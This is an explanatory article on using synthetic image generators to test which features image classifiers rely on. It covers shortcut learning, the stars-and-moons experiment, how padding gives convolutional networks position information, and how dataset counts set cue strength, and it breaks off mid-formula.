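# Synthetic image generators for testing what a classifier has learned

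## Why test accuracy does not show which feature a classifier uses

A synthetic image generator is a program that draws pictures from chosen settings and records those settings for each picture. It is an ordinary drawing program, unlike the AI models that turn a written prompt into an image. Each property the program sets, such as an object's shape, position, size, colour or texture, is called a factor. To find out what an image classifier has learned, researchers train it on generated images that several different rules would label equally well, then test it on images for which those rules give different answers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a well-known example, in which the position of a star or moon predicted the label as reliably as its shape did.

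The method addresses a weakness in how classifiers are usually tested. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospitals, for instance by a metal token on the scans. Because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, it could predict pneumonia reasonably well this way. A good score on scans from the original hospitals could not have revealed the problem.

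### Classifiers and the held-out test

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image as input and outputs a label, such as "landbird" or "waterbird". It learns from a training set, which is a collection of correctly labeled images. The classifier is usually a neural network, which contains many adjustable values called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. The result is a decision rule that assigns a label to every possible image. An ordinary loss depends only on the outputs and the labels, so it does not measure which part of the image led to an output.

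A low loss on the training images shows little by itself, because a table that stored every training image with its label would also achieve it. Researchers therefore set aside a random sample of the images before training and score the trained classifier on those. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

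Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, spell out what the score measures. For a decision rule f and n test images x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, the empirical error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. If ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the empirical error is simply the share of mistakes, and accuracy is one minus that share. The quantity that researchers want is the expected error, the average penalty over everything the source of the images could produce. The empirical error is a valid estimate of it under three conditions: the test images had no influence on the classifier, they are independent draws from one and the same distribution, and there are enough of them.

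The held-out test works well within those limits and has some value outside them. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe an experiment in which Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs, by following the original collection procedure. Well-known classifiers did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. Researchers can therefore use test scores to judge which of two classifiers is likely to do better on similar material. Concluding that a classifier recognises objects by their shape requires assumptions beyond the test score.

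### Fully connected and convolutional networks

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. In a fully connected network, each unit receives every output of the previous layer. A unit in the first layer therefore has a separate weight for each pixel position, or 256 weights for an image of 16 by 16 pixels. A circle in the top left corner is multiplied by different weights than the same circle in the bottom right corner, so what the network learns about circles in one place does not automatically apply in the other.

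A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of the image. A 3 by 3 pixel filter on a greyscale image has nine weights, whatever the image size. If the circle moves two pixels to the right, the filter's response moves with it, a property called equivariance. Many convolutional networks then apply pooling, which keeps only the strongest response within a region. When that region is the whole image, the output no longer depends on where the response occurred, a property called invariance. Sharing weights across positions also reduces the number of training steps needed. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026) analyses a simplified case in which a small convolutional network supplies the correct answers and the positions in the input are uncorrelated. In that case, a network with local filters that do not share weights follows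 the same course of learning but takes exactly *n* times as many steps, where *n* is the number of positions.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook written with AI assistance, compares the two designs on images that a short program can draw. Each 16 by 16 pixel image contains a plus sign or a circle, placed near the centre in the training images and near the corners in the test images. Both networks scored 100 per cent on the training images, so their training scores did not show any difference between them. On the test images, the convolutional network, which pooled over the whole image, again scored 100 per cent, while the fully connected network fell to 73.3 per cent. That is better than guessing, so some of what it learned carried over.

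Convolutional networks can use an object's position to classify it. Geirhos and colleagues say in a footnote that such a network "would be prevented from taking this shortcut by design", where the shortcut is relying on position. Elsewhere in the same article they say only that convolutions make it harder for a model to use location, which fits the evidence better. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, found a surprising amount of information about absolute position inside commonly used convolutional networks. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) explains that many designs end in fully connected layers, which can learn separate weights for each location, and shows that even networks without such layers can use absolute position.

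### Four nested groups of decision rules

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four groups, each contained in the one before. The first group contains every possible rule, including rules that misclassify the training images. For example, if the images show white stars and white moons, the rule "answer 'star' if any pixel is white" labels every moon a star. The second group contains only the rules that fit the training images. Some of these rules overfit, which means they depend on accidental details of those images and fail on new images from the same source.

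A still narrower group of rules also passes a matched test, which uses new images with the same correlations as the training images. This is also called an i.i.d. test, for "independent and identically distributed". Within this group, the intended solution keeps working when those correlations change. The other rules in the group are shortcuts, which fail on images from a different distribution. For the stars and moons, Geirhos and colleagues count at least three rules that pass a matched test. One uses shape, one uses location, and one uses the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars.

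Suppose two rules, f and g, give the same answer on every image a source can produce. Each term of the empirical error is then the same for both, so no number of test images from that source can separate them. A training loss computed from identical outputs cannot separate them either. Rules that rarely disagree are nearly as hard to tell apart. If f and g differ on a share δ of the source's images, their expected accuracies differ by at most δ, and a test of n images contains no disagreement with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. If they disagree on one image in a thousand, a test of a thousand images has about a 37 per cent chance of containing no disagreement.

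The same problem occurs with photographs. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of a standard convolutional network on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. Their mean accuracy on the ordinary test was 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the mean was 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. The spread depended on the alteration (for brightened images it was only 0.3 points), and a copy's score on the ordinary test was a poor guide to its score on the altered ones. Copies with nearly equal accuracy had therefore learned different decision rules.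 The experiment could not establish which features each copy relied on, because the factors that make up a photograph are not recorded with it.

### Shortcuts, and who decides what is intended

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two situations that are both called shortcut learning. In one, the unwanted cue contains information that the wanted features lack. Their example is a skin lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink markings, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs don't show, so the most accurate rule for those images has to use the ink. In the other situation, the wanted features are sufficient and the cue only duplicates their information, so the training data don't determine which of the two the classifier learns to use.

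Not all formal definitions of a shortcut cover both cases. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified definition. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part must add information about the correct answer to what the core part provides during training, but add none once the predictor is in use. This definition covers the ink markings but not a picture in which shape alone determines the label. Position adds no information there, yet a classifier that relies on it will still fail. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the correct one on the whole training domain and is shorter to state, which covers exact duplicates but not the ink markings.

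*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the most convenient definition of a shortcut for work with generators. It defines a correlation between the label and a feature as spurious, even if the correlation is perfect, when the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. In a generated dataset, the intended feature is the factor that the designer wants the classifier to use, and a shortcut cue is another factor that correlates with the label in the training images.

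The feature a classifier is intended to use depends on a person's aim, which the images do not contain. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* illustrates this with a popular test set of waterbirds and landbirds, in which waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. The background is spurious if the aim is to classify the birds by their own characteristics, but relevant if the aim is to classify them by habitat, in which case the plumage is spurious. If every waterbird were on water and every landbird on land, the same images and labels would fit both aims. For most practical problems, nobody can write down the intended rule in full, which is why people use learning from examples instead.

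*Shortcuts*, a plain-language article in The Gradient, concludes that there is no reason to expect a network to prefer shape over location when both solve the task. This is true of the data alone, but the network's design, the loss and the training procedure also affect which rule the network learns, and they can heavily favour one.

### Confounded cues and the smell of paint

Research on animals offers a close precedent. In a laboratory at the University of Oxford, rats appeared to find their way through a complex maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls. This was puzzling because rats have crude colour vision at best. The researchers found that the rats were telling the paints apart by smell. Once the researchers controlled for smell, the rats' apparent skill with colours disappeared. Geirhos and colleagues cite no published experiment for this story, so it is better treated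 as an illustration than as data. They heard it from Nicholas Rawlins, in whose laboratory it happened, in a conversation in the early 1990s, and he confirmed it by email in 2019.

Test accuracy cannot show which of two features a classifier uses if the features always occur together in the test images. The same problem arises with rats in a maze where each wall colour has its own smell. A rat that saw the colours would earn the same score as one that smelled the walls, and more trials in the same maze would measure that score more precisely without showing which sense the rat used. Similarly, the horse Clever Hans seemed to understand spoken questions but turned out to depend on the questioners' facial expressions.

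Two factors are confounded when they vary together in the data, so that you cannot tell from the outcomes which one matters. Colour and smell were confounded in the maze, as background and bird are in many photographs. In causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, "confounder" has the stricter meaning of a common cause of two things. The choice of paint was a confounder in this sense because it determined both the colour and the smell. Machine-learning papers often call the shortcut feature itself a "confounder", which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* advises against.

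### What a generator adds

A researcher with a collection of photographs is in a worse position than the researchers in Oxford, who could change the maze. Some correlations in the photographs also exist in the world, where waterbirds spend more time near water. Others come from how people gathered the pictures, as when a photographer's signature happens to appear only on pictures of waterbirds. The researcher has no complete list of these correlations, and may discover a cue like the metal token on the X-rays only after a classifier has failed. For this reason, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* argues that datasets for studying shortcuts must come with detailed information about the shortcuts they contain.

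A generator provides that information automatically, because the designer sets every factor and has a record of its value in every image. The same program that ties position to shape in the training images can then draw images in which position is random or corresponds to the wrong label, with all other settings unchanged. This controls for position as the maze experiment controlled for smell, and it requires changing only a line of code.

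The designer controls only the properties they thought to set. Because the moons came out smaller than the stars, the number of white pixels also correlated with the label, and a test that varied only location would not have shown whether the classifier used shape or pixel count. With photographs, fixing such an oversight could mean collecting a new dataset. Here, as Geirhos and colleagues note, a test set with randomised object sizes is enough to rule out pixel counting.

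## The star and moon program and what two networks learned from it

The star and moon images come from a short program that Geirhos and colleagues describe in the appendix to their article. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on the images, and both learned to label every training image correctly. When the shapes could appear anywhere in the image, the convolutional network still made no mistakes, while the fully connected network's accuracy fell to about chance. In a footnote, they attribute this difference to convolution itself. That cannot be the whole explanation, because other experiments, some published earlier the same year, showed that convolutional networks can work out an object's position from the edges of the image.

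### The drawing program

Each image is a canvas of 200 by 200 pixels with one shape on it. The training set has 4,000 images, half of them stars and half moons. The program places each star at random in the top right or bottom left quarter, and each moon in the top left or bottom right quarter. The test set has 1,000 stars and 1,000 moons, which can appear anywhere on the canvas. This is called a randomised test because the shortcut cue, here position, carries no information about the label.

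```
draw(shape, region):
    canvas = 200 x 200 grid of zeros
    (row, col) = random place where the whole shape fits in region
    copy the shape's pixels onto canvas at (row, col)
    return canvas, label = shape, record = (shape, row, col)

training set:
    2,000 times: draw(star, top right or bottom left at random)
    2,000 times: draw(moon, top left or bottom right at random)

test set:
    1,000 times: draw(star, whole canvas)
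    1,000 times: draw(moon, whole canvas)
```

Only the region changes between training and testing. The appendix does not specify the shapes' size or whether they can cross the line between two quarters. The pseudocode assumes they cannot.

In the diagonal layout, stars and moons are equally common in the top half of the canvas and equally common in the left half, so neither the row nor the column predicts the label by itself. A classifier that relies on position has to combine the two.

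### Training and results

Geirhos and colleagues trained both networks with the same settings. They trained for five epochs, or passes through the training set, in batches of 100 images, for a total of 200 weight updates. The loss was cross-entropy, which is large when the network assigns the correct label a low probability. They used Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the step for each weight separately, with a very small learning rate of 0.00001.

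Each layer of the convolutional network had 128 channels, meaning 128 filters that each produced a map of responses. The filters had a stride of 2, so they moved across their input two pixels at a time, roughly halving the width of the map at every layer.

| | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Main layers | three layers of 1,024 units | three layers of 128 channels, with 5 by 5 filters |
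| Final step | two outputs | global average pooling, then two outputs |
| Adjustable values, for greyscale images | about 43 million | about 0.8 million |
| Accuracy in training | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the randomised test | 51.0% | 100% |

The fully connected network's score matches what a rule based on the corners would produce. The convolutional network's score rules out dependence on position, but that network could still be counting white pixels.

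### Why position is easy for the fully connected network

The corner rule looks difficult when written in coordinates. Let *u* be +1 for a shape in the right half of the canvas and −1 for one in the left half, and let *v* be +1 for the top half and −1 for the bottom half. Then *u* and *v* are equal for stars and different for moons. This is the exclusive-or problem, a standard example of a rule that no weighted sum can express.

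To see why, suppose that *au* + *bv* + *c* is positive for every star and negative for every moon. The two star quarters require *a* + *b* + *c* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0, and adding these gives *c* > 0. The two moon quarters require −*a* + *b* + *c* < 0 and *a* − *b* + *c* < 0, and adding these gives *c* < 0, which contradicts *c* > 0.

The network's input is 40,000 pixel values, not coordinates. Each value can be taken as 1 if the pixel is lit (part of the shape) and 0 if it is background. In the training images, only stars have lit pixels in the top right and bottom left quarters, and only moons have them in the other two. A single lit pixel is therefore enough to determine the label.

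One unit can use all of these pixels at once. Give it the weight +1 for every pixel in the two star quarters and −1 for every pixel in the two moon quarters, and let it compute

*s* = Σ *w*ₚ*x*ₚ,

where *x*ₚ is the value of pixel *p* and *w*ₚ is its weight. Suppose, for illustration, that a star has 1,600 lit pixels and a moon 1,200. Then *s* is +1,600 for every star and −1,200 for every moon, wherever they lie within their quarters. With the threshold at zero, every training image is at least 1,200 away from it. The rule has become linear because each pixel stands for one combination of row and column, and the network can give every combination its own weight.

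Counting pixels also separates stars from moons, but by a smaller margin. A unit that gives every pixel a weight of +1 computes 1,600 for a star and 1,200 for a moon. The best threshold is 1,400, which is only 200 from either total. The weights would have to be six times as large to increase that distance to 1,200.

Recognising the shape itself is harder still, because a weighted sum of pixels cannot do it when the shape can appear anywhere. If the canvas wraps around at the edges and a shape slides through every position, each of its lit pixels passes over every weight exactly once, so the average of *s* is the number of lit pixels times the average weight. That average depends only on the shape's area. To tell a star from a moon by its outline, the network has to combine several units nonlinearly. It also has to learn this separately for different parts of the canvas, but the training images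 never show a star in the top left or bottom right.

Even a learning rate of 0.00001 is large enough for the network to learn the corner rule, although the trained weights need not look exactly like the corner template. Adam typically moves a weight by about the learning rate at each update. If one update moves all 1,600 weights under a star in the template's direction, the sum for that star rises by 1,600 × 0.00001 = 0.016. A layer with 40,000 inputs commonly starts with random weights between −0.005 and 0.005. These mostly cancel, so the sum over 1,600 pixels typically starts about 0.12 from zero. Seven or eight updates in a consistent direction would move the sum that far, and training made 200 updates.

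On the randomised test, the template gives a star in the top left quarter a sum of −1,600 and labels it a moon. Half the random placements put a shape on the wrong side, so the expected accuracy is 50 per cent.

### How global average pooling discards position

After its last convolutional layer, the convolutional network reduces each channel's map to a single number, the average of all its cells:

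*g*ₖ = (1/*N*) Σ *a*ₖ(*i*, *j*),

where *a*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the response of channel *k* at row *i* and column *j*, and *N* is the number of cells. Suppose that the tip of a star causes a response of 5 in one cell of a map with 625 cells, and all other cells are zero. The average is 0.008 whether that cell is at the top right or the bottom left. The last layer receives only the 128 averages. If it received the full maps instead, it would have a separate weight for each cell and could apply the corner template to the maps.

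Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, measured the effect of this kind of pooling on photographs. They first tested VGG-16, an older convolutional network that ends in large fully connected layers, on pictures from 160 ImageNet categories, shifted by up to 50 pixels in each direction. Its accuracy (on a scale from 0 to 1) was on average 0.09 lower than on centred pictures. Replacing the final block with global average pooling and one small layer reduced this drop to 0.06, and pooling after several earlier stages reduced it to 0.05. Overall accuracy stayed close to the original 0.64 in both cases.

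The remaining loss comes partly from the grid on which a network samples the image. In a simpler experiment with handwritten digits, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found that accuracy rose and fell as they shifted the digit, with a period equal to the size of the pooling window. *Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) notes that stride has a similar effect. In the star and moon network, three layers with a stride of 2 make each step on the final map equal to eight pixels on the canvas. Moving a star by eight pixels moves its responses by one cell, but moving it by three pixels can change the responses. The network still classified every test image correctly. These changes could not help it find the right quarter, because the pattern repeats every eight pixels across the whole canvas.

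### How the edge of an image reveals position

Averaging removes position only if an object causes the same responses everywhere, which may not be true near the edge of the image. A five-pixel-wide filter centred on the first pixel of a row extends two pixels past the edge. Some networks skip such places, which makes the output smaller than the input. Others use zero padding, which surrounds the image with zeros.

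*On Translation Invariance in CNNs* analyses the consequences by counting how many of its weights a filter applies to each pixel. In one dimension, a five-pixel filter applies all five weights to an interior pixel. It applies only one to the first pixel without padding, and three with ordinary zero padding, which adds two zeros on each side. A "full" convolution, which adds four zeros on each side, treats all pixels equally, as does circular padding, which fills the border with values from the opposite side of the image.

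A network can exploit the missing combinations. Take a five-pixel filter whose only nonzero weight is at one end, which shifts the image two pixels to the left. If the first pixel in the row is lit, it moves outside the output and the largest response is 0, whereas if the last pixel is lit, it stays inside and the largest response is 1. The difference therefore remains even after global max pooling. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* confirmed this with a network that had one 5 by 5 filter, zero padding and global max pooling. The network learned to tell perfectly whether the same patch was in the top left or the bottom right of an image.

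Position was the only thing the network could learn in that experiment. Another experiment in the same paper is closer to the stars and moons because its images contain both an intended feature and a shortcut cue. Each image shows a red and a green block of 4 by 4 pixels on a black canvas of 32 by 32. The label depends on which colour is on the left, but in the training images one class is always near the top and the other near the bottom. A network with four convolutional layers and global max pooling was trained on 2,000 images, then tested separately on matched and conflict images. In the conflict images, the classes swapped vertical positions, so colour order and position indicated different labels. The accuracies are averages over ten training runs.

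| Treatment of the edges | Matched test | Conflict test |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Without padding, the network classified almost every image by position, even though it was convolutional and pooled over the whole map. With zero padding, it still did so for more than nine images in ten. The two treatments that give every pixel the same exposure removed the shortcut entirely but lowered the score on the matched test. A researcher who chose a network by that test alone would have picked one that had learned the wrong rule.

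The influence of the edge can reach far into an image. Each cell in a network's later layers depends on a region of the input, called its receptive field, which grows with every layer. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* tested this by placing small photographs in the top left or bottom right of a black square and adding increasingly wide black borders around the square. ResNet-18, a widely used network, could still distinguish the two positions with a border of 128 pixels. In a standard 224-pixel-wide ImageNet picture, no pixel is more than 112 pixels from an edge. BagNet-33, whose receptive field is limited to 33 by 33 pixels, could distinguish the positions only near the edge.

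### Position information after pooling and in pretrained networks

Global average pooling erases where in a map a response occurred but preserves which channel responded. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, showed how much position information can survive this way. They placed small photographs on a black grid and trained a ResNet-18 to identify the occupied square. The network had one final channel per square, and its answer came directly from the channel averages. Its accuracy was 100 per cent on 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 grids.

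A comparison network randomly shuffled the channel averages before its last layer. With zero padding, its accuracy at naming the square dropped to 78.8 per cent on the smallest grid and 21.4 per cent on the largest. Shuffling reduced accuracy much less when the task was to name the object in the photograph. On the largest grid, accuracy was 69.9 per cent with shuffling and 82.1 per cent without it. The order of the channels therefore mattered far more for position than for the object's category.

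Networks also learn position without being trained to report it. In a 2020 paper, Islam and colleagues took networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs, froze their weights and trained one small added layer to predict each pixel's horizontal coordinate from their features. They compared the predicted and true coordinates with a rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement in order and 0 means none. On ordinary photographs, the correlation was 0.74 for VGG-16 and 0.93 for a deep ResNet, but only 0.01 when the added layer worked directly on the pixels. On completely white images, the two networks reached 0.87 and 0.99. A white image contains no objects that could indicate location, so the information had to come from how the networks handled the image's edges.

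In the red and green experiment, the network without padding depended on position most heavily. This appears to conflict with the findings of Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), who reported in *Position, Padding and Predictions* that networks without padding contained the least position information. They trained a five-layer network on small photographs and read the horizontal coordinate from its frozen features. The correlation was 0.41 with zero padding, 0.30 with circular padding and 0.20 with none.

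The results probably differ because the experiments measured different things. A readout from a frozen network measures the position information that the network acquired while learning something else. In the red and green experiment, position predicted the label, so training could shape the filters to extract position. The same is true of a generated dataset with a position cue, so the red and green result is the better guide here. Leaving out the padding therefore does not protect against a position shortcut.

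The colour of a plain background can also change what a convolutional network learns. Islam and colleagues placed photographs on plain canvases divided into 13 by 13 squares and trained networks to classify the objects in them. Without padding, accuracy was 78.8 per cent on a black canvas and 24.9 per cent on a white one. With zero padding, it was 81.7 per cent on black and 79.7 per cent on white. They attribute this to black pixels having the value zero, so that a black canvas surrounds the photograph with the same values as zero padding.

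Other studies describe the same mechanism in practical systems. *An Investigation on The Position Encoding in Vision-Based Dynamics Prediction* (2024) compared several kinds of padding in networks that predict how objects will move. Padding that copied the values at the edge could fail to supply position, because uniform features stayed uniform after padding. *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner* (2026) reports that a drone's planning network performed about as well without a step that had given it position information. The paper's explanation is that zero padding already supplied this information.

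Padding can also be uneven, and according to *Mind the Pad* (2020) this can leave a network with blind spots for small objects. For example, on a 200-pixel canvas with two zeros on each side, a five-pixel filter with a stride of 2 covers both left zeros at its first position in a row but only one of the right zeros at its last.

### Does convolution prevent the corner shortcut "by design"?

The footnote is wrong as a general statement about convolutional networks. The red and green network was convolutional, pooled over the whole map and still learned position instead of the intended feature. The weaker claim, that convolution makes position harder to use, has better support. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, added a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels to the images in four standard datasets, in a different place for each class. They then compared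 accuracy on test images with and without the patch. All three types of network lost accuracy when the patch was missing. Convolutional networks lost the least, fully connected networks lost more, and vision transformers (which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another) lost the most. The paper does not specify whether the convolutional networks ended in global pooling or in fully connected layers, so the result does not show which part of the design helped.

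Insensitivity to position can also come from training. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021) tested many convolutional designs and found that only one, DenseNet-121, was invariant by architecture. All of them could learn to be invariant, for instance by training on ImageNet first, and could lose it in later training. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* trained even DenseNet-121 to distinguish top left from bottom right, so a network that ignores position in one task may still be able to use it in another.

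The footnote is nearly right, however, for the network in the star and moon experiment. The appendix does not state the padding, but the argument works with zero padding or with none. The argument depends on the small receptive field, the simple final step and the diagonal layout.

The receptive field is 5 pixels wide after the first layer, 13 after the second and 29 after the third. Each cell in the last map therefore depends on a window of at most 29 by 29 pixels. Only a linear layer follows the pooling, so the difference between the network's two outputs is a constant plus a sum of contributions, one from each window.

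Now place an identical patch at corresponding points in the four quarters, with the same alignment to the eight-pixel grid. Windows that contain part of the patch but no edge of the canvas contribute the same total, *m*, in every quarter. If the patch is near the top edge, the effect of that edge changes the total by some amount *t*, whether the patch is on the left or the right. Let *b*, *l* and *r* be the corresponding amounts for the bottom, left and right edges. Leaving out the constant, the scores are:

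- top right: *m* + *t* + *r*
- bottom left: *m* + *b* + *l*
- top left: *m* + *t* + *l*
- bottom right: *m* + *b* + *r*

The scores for the two star quarters have the same sum as the scores for the two moon quarters, so no threshold can have both star quarters above it and both moon quarters below it. This is the exclusive-or problem again, because the edges supply something like the coordinates *u* and *v*, and the final layer can only add them.

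The exception is a patch so close to a corner of the canvas that a single window can contain part of it and reach two edges, because the convolutional layers could respond to that combination. Position alone cannot produce the correct labels for shapes farther from the corners, so the network had to use some property of the shapes themselves to reach 100 per cent in training.

Other layouts and networks would not have this protection. If all stars were near the top edge and all moons near the bottom edge, *t* and *b* alone would separate them, much as in the red and green images. A deeper network could also learn the diagonal rule, because its windows can include a shape and two distant edges at once. The ResNet-18 that named every square of a 7 by 7 grid had a separate channel average for each square. Adding the averages for two opposite quarters of the grid and subtracting those for the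 other two would give the corner rule, except for squares on the midlines. Geirhos and colleagues did not train such a network on the stars and moons, so their result does not show whether it would learn the corners or the shapes.

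## How a generator ties a hidden cue to the label

The star and moon program links shape to position through the number of images it makes of each combination. That number is chosen separately from the code that draws a star, which contains nothing about corners. Other generators work the same way.

### The joint table

A designer first chooses the factors and their possible values, and decides which factor sets the label. A joint table then lists every combination of values with the number of images to draw for it. Suppose that shape is the intended feature and colour is the shortcut cue. A training set of 4,000 images could have this table:

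| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 1,900 | 100 |
| Moon | 100 | 1,900 |

The program goes through the table cell by cell. For each image, it picks random values for the factors the table doesn't set, renders the image and stores the settings with it.

```
for each (shape, colour) and its count in the table:
    repeat count times:
        seed = next unused number
        position, rotation = random values from seed
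        image = render(shape, colour, position, rotation)
        save image, label = shape,
             record = (shape, colour, position, rotation, seed)
```

If the designer changes all four counts to 1,000, colour no longer predicts shape. The rendering line stays the same, and every picture in the new dataset could also have appeared in the old one. The confound exists only in the counts, so nobody could find it by examining pictures one at a time.

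*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) introduced a dataset called Trifeature. It contains ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, with 100 versions of each combination at random positions and rotations, for a pool of 100,000 images. To correlate two factors, Hermann and Lampinen paired their values at random, for example triangles with red, and then picked images from the pool so that a chosen share of the triangles was red. Their correlated training sets used seven values of each factor and had 4,900 images, which is the most that a perfect correlation allows (seven matched pairs in seven textures, with 100 versions of each). A program that renders images on demand is not limited by the size of a pool.

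The same reasoning applies to images that already exist. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, describe a confound as a table that crosses the label with the confounding property. In one of their datasets, the label is whether a handwritten digit is 0–4 or 5–9, and the confounding property is whether the handwriting is thin or thick. One of their remedies is to repeat images from the underrepresented cells during training, which changes the counts but not the images.

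### Match probability and mutual information

*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets the strength of a texture cue with a single number, the match probability *p*, which is the share of images in which the cue points to the correct label. Let *y* be the correct label and *t* the label that the cue points to, each with *K* possible values, so that *p* = P(*t* = *y*). The program sets *t* equal to *y* with probability *p* and otherwise picks one of the other *K* − 1 values at random. In the table above, 3,800 of 4,000 images match, so *p* is 0.95. The other 200 are counterexamples, in which the colour points to the wrong shape.

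Match probability can also be converted into mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the labels are equally common, so are the cue's *K* values, and the uncertainty about the cue is log₂ *K*. Once the label is known, the cue has one value with probability *p* and each of the others with probability (1 − *p*)/(*K* − 1). Subtracting the uncertainty that remains gives the formula in Park and colleagues:

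I(Y; T) = log₂ *K* + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ [(1 − *p*)/(*K* − 1)].

With two labels and *p* = 0.95, the cue gives 1 − 0.07 − 0.22 = 0.71 bits of information about the label. This is only 71 per cent of the information needed to determine the label, even though the cue is right 95 per cent of the time.

| Match probability | Counterexamples in 4,000 images | Bits with two labels (maximum 1) | Bits with ten labels (maximum 3.32) |
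|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2,000 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 0.80 | 800 | 0.28 | 1.97 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 0.71 | 2.88 |
| 0.99 | 40 | 0.92 | 3.21 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.32 |

A cue carries no information about the label when its match probability *p* is 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of labels. A match probability of 0.50 is therefore no better than chance with two labels, but five times chance with ten. With two labels and *p* = 0, the cue always points to the wrong label, so a network can use it perfectly by reversing it.

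A percentage in a dataset description may count all the images in which the cue matches the label, or only those in which the generator forces the match. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) uses drawn images in which the brightness of a small square sets the label and the brightness of the background is the cue. The two match in 98 per cent of the training images and the rest are counterexamples, so *p* is 0.98. If a generator with two labels instead chose the background at random in the remaining 2 per cent, half of those images would match by chance, so *p* would be 0.99 and there would be half as many counterexamples.

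A program can treat *p* as a probability for each image or as an exact share of the dataset. If it chooses randomly for each of 4,000 images at *p* = 0.95, the number of counterexamples averages 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. Using an exact share removes this variation, which matters when a researcher compares training sets that differ only slightly in *p*.

### Counts from a correlation coefficient

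Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, set exact counts from a correlation *r* between −1 and 1. They drew eight pairs of features, such as square and circle or striped and solid, to check an explanation tool. Each drawing function takes two yes-or-no flags, one for each feature of the pair, and a random seed. Of N₊ images with the positive label, the number that contain feature A is

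N₊(1 + *r*)/2, rounded down.

With 200 positive images and *r* = 0, the formula for the positive label gives 100 images with feature A. The formula for the negative label, as printed, simplifies to N₋(1 − *r*)/4. With 200 negative images and *r* = 0, it gives only 50, so feature A would still predict the label in a dataset meant to have no correlation. In a second experiment in the same paper, a feature with *r* = −0.8 appears in 10 per cent of the positive images and 90 per cent of the negative ones. The 90 per cent share fits N₋(1 − *r*)/2, so the printed formula probably has an extra division by 2. Counting the stored flags would show which version the program used.

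With the extra halving removed, the probability that the feature matches the label is *p* = (1 + *r*)/2, so *p* = 0.95 corresponds to *r* = 0.9. For testing, Janizek and colleagues drew 50 images for each of the four combinations of flags. They added 10,000 to the seeds so that no test image would repeat a training image.

### Setting reliability and ease of extraction separately

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2024), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues distinguish a cue's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the training label. Availability is how easily a model can extract the cue from the input, regardless of how predictive it is. Two cues that are each right 95 per cent of the time can differ in availability if one is a tint over the whole image and the other is a faint mark in one corner.

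Their generator first picks a label *y*, which is +1 or −1. It then draws two numbers, *z*ₛ for the shortcut cue and *z*_c for the intended feature, from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The means are *y*μₛ and *y*μ_c, both variances are 1, and a covariance σ sets how far the two numbers vary together among images with the same label. The sign of each number indicates the label, and its predictivity *q* is the probability that this sign is correct. To obtain a chosen predictivity, the generator sets

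μ = √2 · erf⁻¹(2*q* − 1),

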